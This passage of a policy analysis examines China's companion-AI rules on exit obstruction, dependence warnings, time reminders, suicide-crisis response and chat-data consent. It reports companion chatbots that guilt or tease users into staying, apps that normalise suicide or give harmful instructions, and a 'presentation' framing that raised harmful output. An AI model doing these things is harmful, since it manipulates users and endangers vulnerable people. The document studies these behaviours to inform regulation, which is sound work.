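| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 0.43 |

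All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer. The effect sizes look large partly because hardly anyone kept talking after a neutral farewell, and even the strongest reply added only about 80 seconds on average. The participants were paid, had no history with the companion, and had been told when to say goodbye. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find it much harder to leave.

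Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger led people to answer back after all five replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In 250 conversations where the participant sent at least one more message, 43% of participants replied politely and 75% repeated that they were leaving. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

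The most effective reply, "one more thing", also provoked the least resentment. Another 1,137 people read the exchanges and thought all five replies were more manipulative than a neutral one. But "one more thing" did not make them more likely to say they would quit the app or criticise it to others, while "I need you" did. A regulator that relied on complaints would therefore hear mostly about pleas like "I need you" and miss the tactic that keeps people in the conversation longest. Article 19 covers both tactics, because it does not require the user to feel manipulated or to suffer harm.

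The rule's main weakness is that it does not specify what counts as asking to leave. A provider could argue that only a command it has chosen, such as "exit", is a keyword, and that "goodnight" is ordinary conversation. Ordinary goodbyes are not difficult to detect, though. De Freitas and colleagues used a list of 60 expressions, including abbreviations and misspellings, and found a farewell in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three sets of chat records. This method would make mistakes in role-play, where a character may say goodbye as part of the story. Asking whether the user wants to stop would resolve most of these cases, provided the app asked only once.

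### How to prove an objective

Article 9 of the draft required providers to be able to protect users' mental health, guide them on emotional boundaries and warn of dependence. It also barred providers from having a "design objective" of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction and dependence.

Few product managers would write in a plan that they want users to become addicted, so an inspector would usually need indirect evidence. The best places to look are the model's instructions, the product teams' targets and the results of A/B tests, which compare how different users respond to two versions of a feature. Suppose a company tested a polite goodbye against one that pressed users to stay, and chose the second because it kept them up later. Its records would show that it wanted to stop people leaving, but the inspector would still have to link longer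 chats to dependence.

The chats alone are weaker evidence. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the replies came from deliberate instructions, from training that rewarded engagement or from patterns the model had learned by accident, or whether the designers knew about them. On apps where users create the characters, a possessive boyfriend may reflect the wishes of the user who wrote him rather than the company's. But Flourish shows that an app can let people leave without pressuring them. If a company knew that its own app did so far less often and changed nothing, an inspector could reasonably begin to infer an objective.

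Article 10 of the final measures replaces "design objective" with "service objective". This shifts the focus from how providers design services to how they run them, though Latham & Watkins still summarise the rule as one about design. The article also replaces "design" with "deployment" in its list of the stages at which providers have safety duties. This makes it easier to hold a company responsible for targets it adopts after launch, or for how it uses a model that another company designed. But the term "service objective" could also help providers, because a single feature can have its own design objective, whereas a company might claim that its service as a whole is meant for companionship, whatever the purpose of one notification or reward scheme.

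A rule based on effects would avoid much of this argument. Rauh and colleagues use a definition of "dark patterns", or manipulative design, that applies "regardless of designer intent". In one *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) test, an AI evaluator looks for cliffhangers, guilt over the user's absence and invitations to return that serve no concrete task. A regulator could run a similar test on thousands of conversations. The test would need adapting because its instructions specifically mention users who have asked for a chatty friend or companion, which everyone on a companion app has done. Xin similarly calls for turning the measures' principles into auditable product rules in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026).

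### A plea at bedtime

Suppose a woman tells her virtual boyfriend that she's going to sleep, the chatbot replies, "Don't leave me yet. I get so lonely without you," and she stays for another twenty minutes.

Under the draft, the exit rule fits best if "goodnight" counts as a request to leave. The provider could reply that the exit button worked and that words alone do not obstruct anyone. An inspector could also call the plea an emotional trap, though staying up for twenty minutes is not obviously an unreasonable decision. The ban on manipulation that harms mental health would require some sign of harm, which one conversation is unlikely to provide. The plea contains no false promise and does not damage any of her relationships, and a single reply does not prove a design objective.

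The final measures strengthen the exit case. Article 19 treats continuing the interaction as obstructing an exit, so the provider can no longer rely on the working button. But the manipulation clause becomes harder to use, because twenty minutes of lost sleep probably does not harm her lawful rights and interests. That could change if the boyfriend persuaded her to buy a costly gift before she left.

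The catering ban fits this case poorly, even if the plea comes every night and she starts cancelling plans with friends. Catering means giving users what they want, and this boyfriend is asking her to look after him. Chen and Hiniker found that such neediness can also make people attached. The woman who used Maoxiang had to keep reassuring her companion that she loved him, and she came to think that he might need company more than she did. A regulator could argue that a needy character caters to a user's wish to feel needed, but that stretches the meaning of "cater". The ban on making dependence a service objective fits better, if the company's records show that it wanted these pleas to bring users back.

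Article 19 probably does not help if an AI boyfriend lets a user leave and then sends a notification at one in the morning to say it misses her, because she has already left the conversation. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed received messages like this while visiting her real boyfriend. Her AI companion asked why she was "with a person and not me right now".

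## Telling users it is AI, warning of dependence and the two-hour reminder

Article 16 of the CAC's draft required providers to show prominently that the user was talking to an AI and not a person. They also had to display a pop-up or similar message saying that an AI had generated the conversation. This message had to appear when someone first used the service, when they logged in again, and whenever the provider detected excessive dependence or signs of addiction. Article 17 required another pop-up asking users to pause if they had used the service continuously for more than two hours.

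Neither article required the provider to end the session, so users could close every pop-up and keep talking. If "logging in again" meant entering a password or code, a daily user might not have seen the login message for months, since phone apps usually keep people signed in. If it meant reopening the app, the user would have seen the message several times a day and probably stopped reading it.

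Early news coverage confused these messages. Bloomberg Law's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025) said that services would have to tell users every two hours that they were dealing with AI. But the two-hour reminder in Article 17 was to take a break, and Article 17 did not specify whether it had to be repeated.

### How a provider would recognise dependence

The first paragraph of Article 11 required providers to be able to recognise a user's state. They had to assess users' emotions and dependence on the product, while protecting their privacy, and intervene if they found "extreme emotions and addiction". Taken literally, the "and" would have excluded addicted users who showed no extreme emotions. Singer and Sheehan translate the phrase as "extreme emotions or addiction", which makes more sense.

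The CAC did not specify what providers should look for. These are some of the likelier signals, each with an innocent explanation.

| Possible signal | Innocent explanation | What the provider must examine |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions get longer every week | A long illness, or exam practice | Usage logs |
| Most chats take place after midnight | Shift work | Usage logs |
| The user returns minutes after saying goodbye | A forgotten question | Usage logs and the goodbye |
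| The user is distressed after an outage | Annoyance that a paid service failed | Chats |
| The user says the companion has replaced her friends | A joke, or a line in a role-play | Chats |

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) examines three signs that addiction researchers commonly use: salience (the companion dominates someone's thoughts), tolerance (they need more and more of it) and withdrawal (they feel bad without it). Usage logs can contain hints of tolerance, but salience and withdrawal are hard to detect unless the user mentions them. The study also suggests that some people grow closer to a companion through cheerful conversation alone, so a detector that looked only for sadness would miss them.

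Hours of use are a poor guide to dependence, just as they are to sustained emotional interaction. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that two people can use AI for similar amounts of time, one for casual enjoyment and the other as a central way of managing their emotions. There is also no agreed diagnosis to rely on, since the evidence on companion AI does not establish emotional dependency as a clinical disorder, according to the systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*. This helps to explain why the draft set no threshold. The obvious place for a threshold is the mandatory standard that TC260 is still preparing.

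Even a good detector of dependence would raise many false alarms. Suppose an app has a million users, 2% of whom are dependent, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It would flag 18,000 dependent users and 49,000 others, so nearly three-quarters of the warnings would go to the wrong people. That may be acceptable when the only result is a pop-up, but much less so if the provider locks the account or calls a relative.

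董 and 汪 propose a risk test at the outset and adding mental condition to the criteria for identifying vulnerable users. With a questionnaire, people would at least know they were being assessed. But they would also have to reveal something about their mental health before they could use the app, and those who most wanted a companion would have a reason to answer dishonestly.

### The privacy cost of looking

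To learn more than usage logs show, a provider has to analyse what users say. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) set out instructions for sorting users' messages by how much they revealed. Personal details marked high self-disclosure, and emotions, thoughts and struggles also counted as self-disclosure. A companion app that used this method to look for dependence would have to apply it to every user, because it cannot know beforehand who is dependent.

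*Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) describes how people who confide in a companion expect the confidentiality of a friend, although a company holds their data. Under Article 11, the company would also have held its own judgement of the user's mental state. That judgement could count as health data, which Chinese law treats as sensitive, yet the draft did not specify how long a provider could keep it. Nor did it specify whether the marketing department could use it to identify the most attached users, who are also the most likely to pay to keep their companion.

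Automation somewhat reduces the intrusion on users' privacy. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and MIT used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, so no employee had to read them all, but the software still analysed what people had written. A provider could protect users' privacy better by running the detector on their phones, showing the warning there and storing no score.

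Another standard under discussion at TC260, on AI users' personal information, could conflict with dependence detection. According to SESEC, it would have services offer a privacy mode that blocks cloud transmission and long-term storage. A detector on the company's servers could not analyze those chats, so a dependent user could avoid assessment by turning the mode on.

### What the final measures changed

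The five issuing bodies dropped the draft's pop-ups at first use and login. Article 18 of the final measures, in City-Yuwa's translation, requires providers to label AI-generated content and take "effective measures" to tell users they are dealing with an AI service, not a person. The pop-up for excessive dependence or signs of addiction remains.

The law drops the draft's explicit duty to assess users' emotions and dependence, but providers must still watch for problems. Article 10 requires them to be able to warn of excessive dependence, and Article 13 requires them to identify safety risks promptly while protecting privacy and personal information. If they find that a user is in an extreme emotional state, they must generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help.

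Under Article 10, a provider that never looks for dependence would have a poor defence for omitting the dependence pop-up, even if it argued that the pop-up is due only when it "finds" dependence. It can hardly claim to be able to warn users if it monitors nothing. The change does give providers more room to choose a less intrusive method, such as checking usage logs first and analysing chats only when the logs show worrying use.

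The time reminder became milder but more frequent. Under the draft, providers had to remind users to pause. Under the final version, they must remind users to mind how long they have been using the service, each time continuous use passes another two hours. The reminder can also appear in the conversation itself, so a virtual boyfriend could deliver it in character, perhaps by saying, "We've been talking for two hours, but I never notice the time with you." That arguably satisfies the wording of Article 18 while encouraging the user to stay. The ban on obstructing an exit would not apply, because the user has not asked to leave.

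Article 18 sets out the two-hour reminder in a separate sentence, with continuous use as the only condition. Xinhua also lists it separately from the dependence pop-up, and *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026), an article for the state magazine Beijing Review, does the same. Latham & Watkins misstate the condition by listing the reminder among the things a provider must do when a user shows signs of dependence or addiction, and Sixth Tone reports it in much the same way. A company that followed the law firm's summary would send reminders only to users it had flagged, and would break the rule for everyone else.

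### One evening under both texts

Suppose a woman who has used a companion app for a month talks to her virtual boyfriend from 19:00 to 23:30 without a break.

| Time | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| 19:00, she opens the app | Notice that she is talking to an AI; a pop-up if this counts as logging in again | Notice that she is talking to an AI; no login pop-up |
| Just after 21:00 | Pop-up asking her to pause | Reminder to mind the time, in the chat or as a pop-up |
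| Just after 23:00 | Perhaps a second pop-up | Second reminder |
| Whenever the provider detects dependence | Pop-up saying that the content is AI-generated | Pop-up saying that the content is AI-generated |

Under both texts she can ignore every message and talk for four and a half hours.

The result also depends on what "continuous" means, which neither text defines. If the app restarts its clock after ten minutes without activity, and she makes tea from 20:50 to 21:00 and showers from 22:50 to 23:00, her evening would consist of two stretches of 110 minutes and one of 30. She would spend four hours and ten minutes talking to her companion without receiving a time reminder.

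If the clock paused during her breaks instead of restarting, the reminders would arrive at 21:10 and 23:20. Pausing the clock seems closer to the rule's purpose, although a provider could reasonably reply that the reminder is meant to produce a ten-minute break. A standard would have to specify how long a break must last before the clock restarts, and whether use means having the app open or exchanging messages, because people often text a companion while doing something else.

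Someone who talks to an AI companion for 90 minutes every night never receives the two-hour reminder, even if she has given up her friends for the companion, and could receive only the dependence pop-up.

Neither the draft nor the final law gives a reason for choosing two hours. New York and California chose three hours for their own repeated notices, according to Singer and Sheehan and the law firm William Fry.

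### Does long use make people dependent?

The most complete controlled evidence comes from a four-week trial that OpenAI and MIT ran with 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. *Investigating Affective Use* scores loneliness from 1 to 4, and emotional dependence and problematic use from 1 to 5. All three scores came from questionnaires, which suggests that a company would find it hard to measure the same things from chats alone.

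*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Voice at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to produce less emotional dependence than open-ended ones, so intimate talk may be a poor warning sign of dependence.

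The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the topic but not the amount of use. The link between heavy use and loneliness could therefore run either way, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The paper argues that high usage alone cannot explain the outcomes. The researchers also asked participants for only about five minutes of use a day, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens after two hours in one sitting.

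Studies of people who chose to use companions also leave it unclear whether heavy use harms people or unhappy people use companions more. *The Rise of AI Companions* surveyed more than 1,100 users of Character.AI and found lower well-being among those who used it for companionship, especially if they used it heavily and confided in it a lot. 杨 cites a two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users in which companions eased loneliness but long-term use was linked to anxiety and depression. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* counts nine articles that note a risk of emotional dependence, which is much weaker evidence than measuring that risk.

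This evidence gives regulators a reason to watch heavy use, but none of it points to two hours as the moment when harm begins.

### Does it help to be told that a companion is a machine?

段 and colleagues write that people are much less likely to become emotionally dependent when they clearly know they are talking to a machine. They offer no evidence for this, and most users seem to know without being told. In an experiment on political persuasion, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) divided about 1,500 people into three groups. One saw a label saying that the chatbot was an AI, another saw a disclosure that it intended to persuade them, and the third saw neither. Even in the third group, 98% correctly said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, compared with 99% in the other two.

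These participants were discussing policy, not talking to a voice clone of a dead parent. A notice could matter more for young children or people with dementia. But a typical adult with a virtual partner probably learns nothing from the dependence pop-up that she didn't know when she downloaded the app.

The same experiment shows how hard it would be to check whether a notice is "effective" by asking users about it. Of the people who had seen no label, 29.5% said they remembered one, while about a fifth of those who had seen the disclosure about persuasion did not remember it. That disclosure still reduced persuasion, perhaps because it told people something new. A companion app might do more good by telling users that the company earns money when they stay longer, although the experiment did not test that.

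A user may also know that a companion is software and still believe that it has feelings. Earlier research cited in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects* found that people dependent on Replika often saw it as having needs and emotions they had to look after. *How AI Companionship Develops* found that seeing a companion as having more agency, or a will of its own, increased salience, tolerance and withdrawal. A message such as "this character is not lonely when you are away" would address that belief directly, whereas "AI generated this content" does not.

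Researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that compulsory reminders that users are talking to a chatbot may worsen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Someone who turns to a companion chatbot because nobody else will listen may take the reminder as proof that she is alone. They expect less risk in lighter conversations, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. Campos-Castillo also mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality.

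Their paper is an opinion piece, not an experiment, and one tragic message cannot show how a reminder affects most people. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them. Their argument still applies closely to the Chinese rule, because the dependence pop-up targets the users they worry about. Liu Xiaochun, a Chinese academic quoted by Xinhua, favours a blunt message for people who confuse virtual and real relationships: "This is a machine, not a real person." She would also encourage them to spend more time with friends and family, though this may be less helpful to people without either.

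Under the final measures, if a dependent user becomes extremely upset, Article 13 requires calming content and Article 18 requires a conspicuous message that the comfort comes from an AI. A careful provider would calm the user first and show the message later, but Article 18 does not specify whether the provider may delay the message.

### What China's gaming limits suggest

In November 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming a day, or three hours on public holidays, and it tightened these limits in 2021. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) compared records of more than 7 billion hours of play from before and after the 2019 limit and found no meaningful fall in heavy gaming. Accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week afterwards, an increase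 the researchers considered too small to matter.

The records did not identify players' ages, so adults' play could have masked a fall in children's play. They also covered only part of the industry. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the limit did not change gaming overall than that it failed to reduce play among minors.

If a compulsory limit had so little visible effect, a reminder that users can dismiss may well have less. The comparison isn't exact, because teenagers had a strong reason to get around the gaming limit, for example by borrowing a parent's account, while an adult who has lost track of time might welcome a reminder. The law no longer lets companies withhold the two-hour reminder from a comparison group, but they could fairly easily test an extra reminder at one hour by showing it to randomly chosen users and seeing whether those users went to bed earlier.

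## What a service must do when a user talks of suicide or self-harm

Article 11 of the draft required a stronger response as the danger to the user grew. The CAC's Chinese text set out three levels:

1. When a provider found a user in a state of extreme emotion, it had to take "necessary measures" to intervene.
2. When it found a high-risk tendency that threatened the user's life, health or property, it had to send a reply prepared in advance. The reply had to calm the user, encourage them to seek help and offer a way to reach professionals.
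3. When a user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm, a person had to take over the conversation, and the provider had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact promptly.

The draft gave no examples. "I can't stop crying" might show extreme emotion, "everyone would be better off without me" suggests a high-risk tendency, and "I'm going to end my life tonight" is an explicit statement of suicidal intent. Many real messages are harder to classify. Zhao Wenya, a lawyer at Beijing Ocean Law Firm, told Sixth Tone that algorithms would need to get better at recognising language cues, including those that reveal suicidal intent.

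A user who explicitly talks of suicide also shows a high-risk tendency, so the service would have to both send the prepared reply and have a human take over. This is practical because the service can send the reply at once, while an employee is still reading the chat, and clinicians can check the wording beforehand. The drawback is that the tone would change suddenly, for example from a tender boyfriend's to that of impersonal medical advice.

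Providers had to collect guardian or emergency contact details at registration only from minors and older users. A provider could therefore have nobody to call when a 30-year-old reached the highest level.

Article 23 of the draft could have worked against Article 11. If a provider found that a user had "major hidden safety dangers", it had to restrict, suspend or end that person's service, keep records and report to the authorities. The CAC may have meant people who misuse an app, and lawyers writing for CTILS translate the phrase as a user who "poses a significant security risk". But the Chinese wording could also describe a suicidal user, who would then lose the companion during a crisis.

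### How many alarms would be correct

Before anyone can take over a chat, software has to find it. False alarms are probably a bigger problem here than with dependence, because fewer users are at risk of suicide. Let *p* be the share of users at risk. The detector's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of those users it flags, and its specificity, *c*, is the share of everyone else it correctly leaves alone. Then:

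share of alarms that are correct = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

If a service has a million users and 0.15% of them are at risk, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk and miss 150. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only about 12% of the 11,335 alarms would be correct.

The 0.15% figure matches the best-known estimate for a real chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Those signs are close to the draft's trigger for human takeover, although the estimate leaves out self-harm without suicidal intent. Because the estimate is weekly, a provider with a million weekly users would face roughly 11,300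 alarms a week.

There are fewer measurements of how well detectors work. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen real conversations without knowing how the software had rated them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. An AI judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, so 55% of its alarms were correct. That is higher than the 12% mainly because of the users, since 1% of these conversations involved suicide or self-harm. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, about 15% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

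Six cases are also too few to establish that a detector misses nobody, and the study's confidence interval for sensitivity goes as low as 54%. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test set labelled by clinicians, found a similarly wide range among Alibaba's Qwen models, which detected between 55.6% and 96.3% of cases of current, active suicidal thinking. Those models are now old and small, but a company trying to keep costs down might well use a small model to screen every message.

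The table applies these values to a million weekly users, 1,500 of them at risk. The last row combines the weakest Qwen result with the specificity measured on Ash.

| Detector | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct | At-risk users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 150 |
| As measured on Ash | 1,500 | about 8,400 | 15% | 0 |
| Weakest Qwen sensitivity, Ash specificity | 834 | about 8,400 | 9% | 666 |

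All three rows assume that the software judges each user once a week. If it judges every message instead, each message adds another chance of error. A user who sends 100 harmless messages a week to a detector with 99% specificity per message has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Errors on one person's messages tend to repeat, so the real figure would be lower, but a provider would still need specificity much better than 99% per message. A minimum accuracy standard would therefore mean very little unless it specified whether accuracy is measured per message or per user per week.

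Role-play will cause many of the false alarms on companion apps, since a character in a tragedy may talk of dying. When a service misses a real case, it is often because the user said nothing explicit. One Ash user had given the chatbot a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and degrees of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not react. *Helping people when they need it most* describes a related problem, in which OpenAI's classifier sometimes underestimated how severe a message was.

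### The staff a takeover would need

The draft did not specify who should take over a chat, what training they needed, how quickly they had to act or when they could hand the user back to the AI. Any estimate of the staff required therefore depends on assumptions. If an employee spends three minutes checking each alarm in the first row of the table and 45 minutes talking with each user who is really at risk, then for every million weekly users the checks take 567 hours a week and the conversations 1,013. The provider would need about 53 people to do this work if each spent 30 hours a week on it.

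Xingye had 4.6 million monthly users, according to the tracker Aicpb.com, as quoted by Sixth Tone. If all of them opened the app every week, the service would need about 240 people. The real number would be lower because many monthly users do not open the app every week, but busy nights would raise it.

A small app with 20,000 weekly users would have only enough work for about one person, but keeping one employee on duty day and night takes nearly six people working 30-hour weeks. A start-up could share a crisis team with other apps, but the team would need access to private chats from all of them.

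### How chatbots respond to suicidal users

How much a person is needed depends partly on how well the AI handles these conversations alone. Companion apps did very badly in the most relevant recent test. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play six suicidal users, from a teenage girl to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each with live products. In half of them the user had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and in the rest the user described a plan. Another AI model then marked harmful and protective behaviour in every reply.

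| Service | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85.0% to 92.5% |

The worst Character.AI character was the one presented as a therapist. The companion apps scored 5.4% on referring users to crisis help, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots. In 70.8% of the companion-app conversations that involved a suicide plan, the app glorified or normalised suicide, moved the user closer to acting or gave harmful instructions.

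Character.AI's characters were also worse at recognising danger when it was more serious. They fully recognised it in 61.7% to 88.3% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 16.7% to 28.3% of those in which the user had a plan. A provider that relied on the character to call for human help would therefore have missed many of the people for whom the CAC designed the takeover. A separate detector is not enough on its own either. In an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the app's safety classifier had missed, and the chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. Using two independent checks will probably catch more cases than relying on one good check.

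Liao and colleagues tested no Chinese apps. Tests of general assistants do include Chinese models, which perform much like their American rivals. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 English conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors, and scored the replies against a checklist for each case. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max met 77.6% of the weighted criteria and Moonshot's Kimi K2P6 met 75.2%, both a little above the median of 71.4%. The best model reached 88.4%, and replies that clinicians had prepared with the checklist in front of them reached 98.7%.

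The models were better at recognising a crisis than at responding to it. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had asked for. The researchers examined 200 of these conversations and found that in 94.5% the model still offered some route to human help, though often an incomplete or generic one.

Older Chinese models were also easy to mislead. Stamatis and colleagues tested whether models would produce harmful content about suicide and self-harm. DeepSeek V3 did so in 12.5% of its replies and Kimi K2 in 12.7%. When the researchers added that the request was for a presentation, the rates rose to 29.6% and 58.1%. GPT-5.1 produced harmful content in 44% of its replies to the plain prompts, so the weakness is not specific to Chinese models.

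None of these tests covers a Chinese companion app talking to someone in Chinese. *DistressBench* is based on American crisis services, whereas a user in Chengdu would need a local service or 12356, China's national psychological support line. Neither the draft nor the final measures name 12356, so a provider can decide which help to offer. A provider could easily add the number to a prepared reply, but the user would still have to call it.

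### A stranger in the conversation

Singer and Sheehan call human takeover a "logistically complicated" requirement. They also report an objection from Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, that suddenly bringing another person into a sensitive conversation could make things worse if the user believes it is private. The user would learn in a crisis that the company had been watching, and might close the app or speak less plainly next time.

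The draft did not require the employee to announce the takeover. An employee who wrote as the boyfriend to try to avoid the shock would have deceived the user, and the compulsory notice that she was talking to an AI would have been false.

Daum's objection is an argument about how people are likely to react, not a finding, and some users would surely be relieved to reach a human. But false alarms strengthen the objection. If an app automatically handed over every chat flagged by the detector in the first row of the table, a stranger would enter seven harmless conversations for every one with a person at risk. Having an employee read each flagged chat first would prevent most of these intrusions, but the employee would still see the harmless chats.

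Contacting the family can do more lasting damage. A girl may be suicidal because her father beats her, and he may be the guardian on file. A student may have told only his AI companion that he is gay. The draft had no exception for contacts who endanger the user, and it did not limit what the provider could tell them.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a more cautious system. Adults can choose one contact, who must accept the role before the feature works. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case and aim to finish within an hour. If the contact is notified, they receive a short message giving the general reason for concern but no chat details. These safeguards address much of the danger to the user, but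 the system protects only people who chose a contact in advance, and an hour's wait could be too long for someone who intends to act that night.

The case for intervening is still strong. Some people tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else, so the provider may be the only one who knows they are at risk. OpenAI cites expert guidance that social connection is one of the most important protections against suicide. If Chinese companion apps behave like the ones Liao and colleagues tested, a provider that does nothing could also leave a suicidal person alone with a character that encourages their plan rather than a kind listener.

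This is a reason to bring in a person, but more carefully than Article 11 required. The app could offer to connect the user with a person while a trained employee checks the alarm. If she refused and the danger seemed immediate, the employee could still step in openly.

### What the final measures changed

The five issuing bodies removed the duty to have a person take over the chat. In City-Yuwa's translation, Articles 12 and 13 of the final measures keep the duty to intervene and extend the duty to contact someone.

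| Situation | Draft Article 11 | Final Articles 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme emotion | "Necessary measures" to intervene | Calming content and encouragement to seek help |
| High-risk tendency, not yet explicit | Prepared reply with a route to professional help | No separate duty |
| Clear statement of suicide or self-harm | Human takeover and prompt contact with a guardian or emergency contact | Help or other necessary intervention, and the same prompt contact |
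| Serious financial loss | Prepared reply if the provider found a high risk to property | Help or other necessary intervention, and prompt contact |
| Who must give contact details | Minors and older users | All users |

Article 13 requires "necessary measures", such as providing help, but does not require a person to deliver them. A provider may still have a human take over the conversation, or it may leave the whole conversation to the AI. The law therefore drops the draft's human takeover requirement, which was the most expensive part of the draft and the part Daum objected to.

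The loss of the middle level has attracted less attention but could affect more people. Under the draft, an app would have had to direct a user who hinted at suicide to professional help. The final text does not explicitly require the app to tell her where to find help, even if she is in an extreme emotional state. *DistressBench* found that general chatbots often handle this step badly. The general duty in Article 13 to respond to safety risks might still require it, though a company could reasonably disagree.

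The draft already listed financial loss as a risk, but the service must now also call the user's family. The duty applies when a user is facing a serious loss or has already suffered one. A call could do a lot of good if a user is about to send his savings to a fraudster and his daughter can stop him. It makes less sense if he mentions that he lost money on shares last year and has never told his wife. Article 13 sets no amount or time limit, and such losses are probably much more common than suicidal plans.

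Article 12 requires providers to ask users for their age, the details of a guardian or emergency contact, and other necessary information. This gives the provider someone to reach for an adult user who would otherwise have no contact on file, but the provider does not have to check that the number works or that the contact has agreed. A user who wants privacy can enter a second phone number of her own, and a user who names a real contact may share that person's details without asking them.

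The final text also resolves the problem with draft Article 23. Article 24, which replaces it, covers serious safety risks in the service rather than in the user, and no longer requires the provider to report to the authorities.

Without the takeover, no rule expressly requires a person to check an alarm before the provider contacts the family. A provider could have its software text families automatically, and the detector in the first row of the table would then wrongly alarm almost 10,000 families a week for every million users. The higher fines for breaches that endanger life and cause harm give companies a reason to make their detectors very sensitive. Checking each alarm for three minutes before contacting anyone would take about 19 employees per million weekly users, roughly a third of the staff the draft's takeover would have needed.

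## Chat records, deletion and consent to train on them

Articles 14 and 15 of the draft limited what a provider could do with "interaction data". The CAC's Chinese text gave chat records as an example but did not define the term. The term presumably also covered voice recordings, pictures and any notes the app makes so that a companion can remember its user.

If a woman told her virtual boyfriend about a quarrel with her sister, Article 14 required the provider to protect that message with encryption, access controls and security audits. Encryption makes a stolen copy useless without the key, access controls limit which employees can open the message, and audits help to show who did. None of these measures keeps the message from the company itself, because its software has to read the message to answer it.

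The five issuing bodies left security audits out of the matching list in Article 16 of the final measures, according to City-Yuwa's translation. The list is open-ended, so a regulator could still expect audits. Without them, a provider would struggle to show that no employee had read a chat. Neither text limits how long a provider can keep chats. China's Personal Information Protection Law allows providers to keep them only for the shortest time necessary for the purpose. But users expect a companion to remember them, so a provider could argue that it needs their chats for years.

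### Passing a message to someone else

Both the draft and the final text bar a provider from giving interaction data to a third party unless the law provides otherwise or the "rights holder" explicitly agrees. The rights holder is probably the user. A chat can also contain information about other people, such as the user's sister, but a provider could hardly ever share a chat if everyone mentioned in it had to agree.

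A start-up that rents its model from another company has to send that company every message to get a reply. The Personal Information Protection Law distinguishes between a contractor that handles data on a company's instructions and a recipient that decides for itself how to use it. A model supplier that only generates replies looks like a contractor, so the start-up probably does not need extra consent. If the supplier also trains its own models on the messages, it is using them for its own purposes, and the start-up would need the user's consent first.

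The ban should not stop companies from carrying out their duty to call a user's emergency contact, because the same law allows them to handle personal information without consent when an emergency threatens someone's life, health or property. Sending the contact a transcript would be much harder to justify.

### What separate consent means

Separate consent has to concern one use of a person's data, whereas people often give ordinary consent to many uses at once by accepting a privacy policy. China's regulations on network data security, which are among the laws the CAC based the draft on, define separate consent as specific and explicit consent to a particular kind of processing. A sentence in the terms of service would not qualify, but a screen that asked only whether the company could train its models on a user's chats, and let her refuse, probably would.

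The Personal Information Protection Law also forbids a company to refuse service to someone who withholds consent, unless it needs the data to provide the service. A companion app can answer messages without training on them, so a provider could not require users to agree to training. The provider might still offer free membership in exchange for consent, or have a virtual boyfriend ask a user, in character, to help him understand her better. Neither the draft nor the final version addresses such requests, but consent has to be voluntary, and a user may find it hard to refuse a companion she loves.

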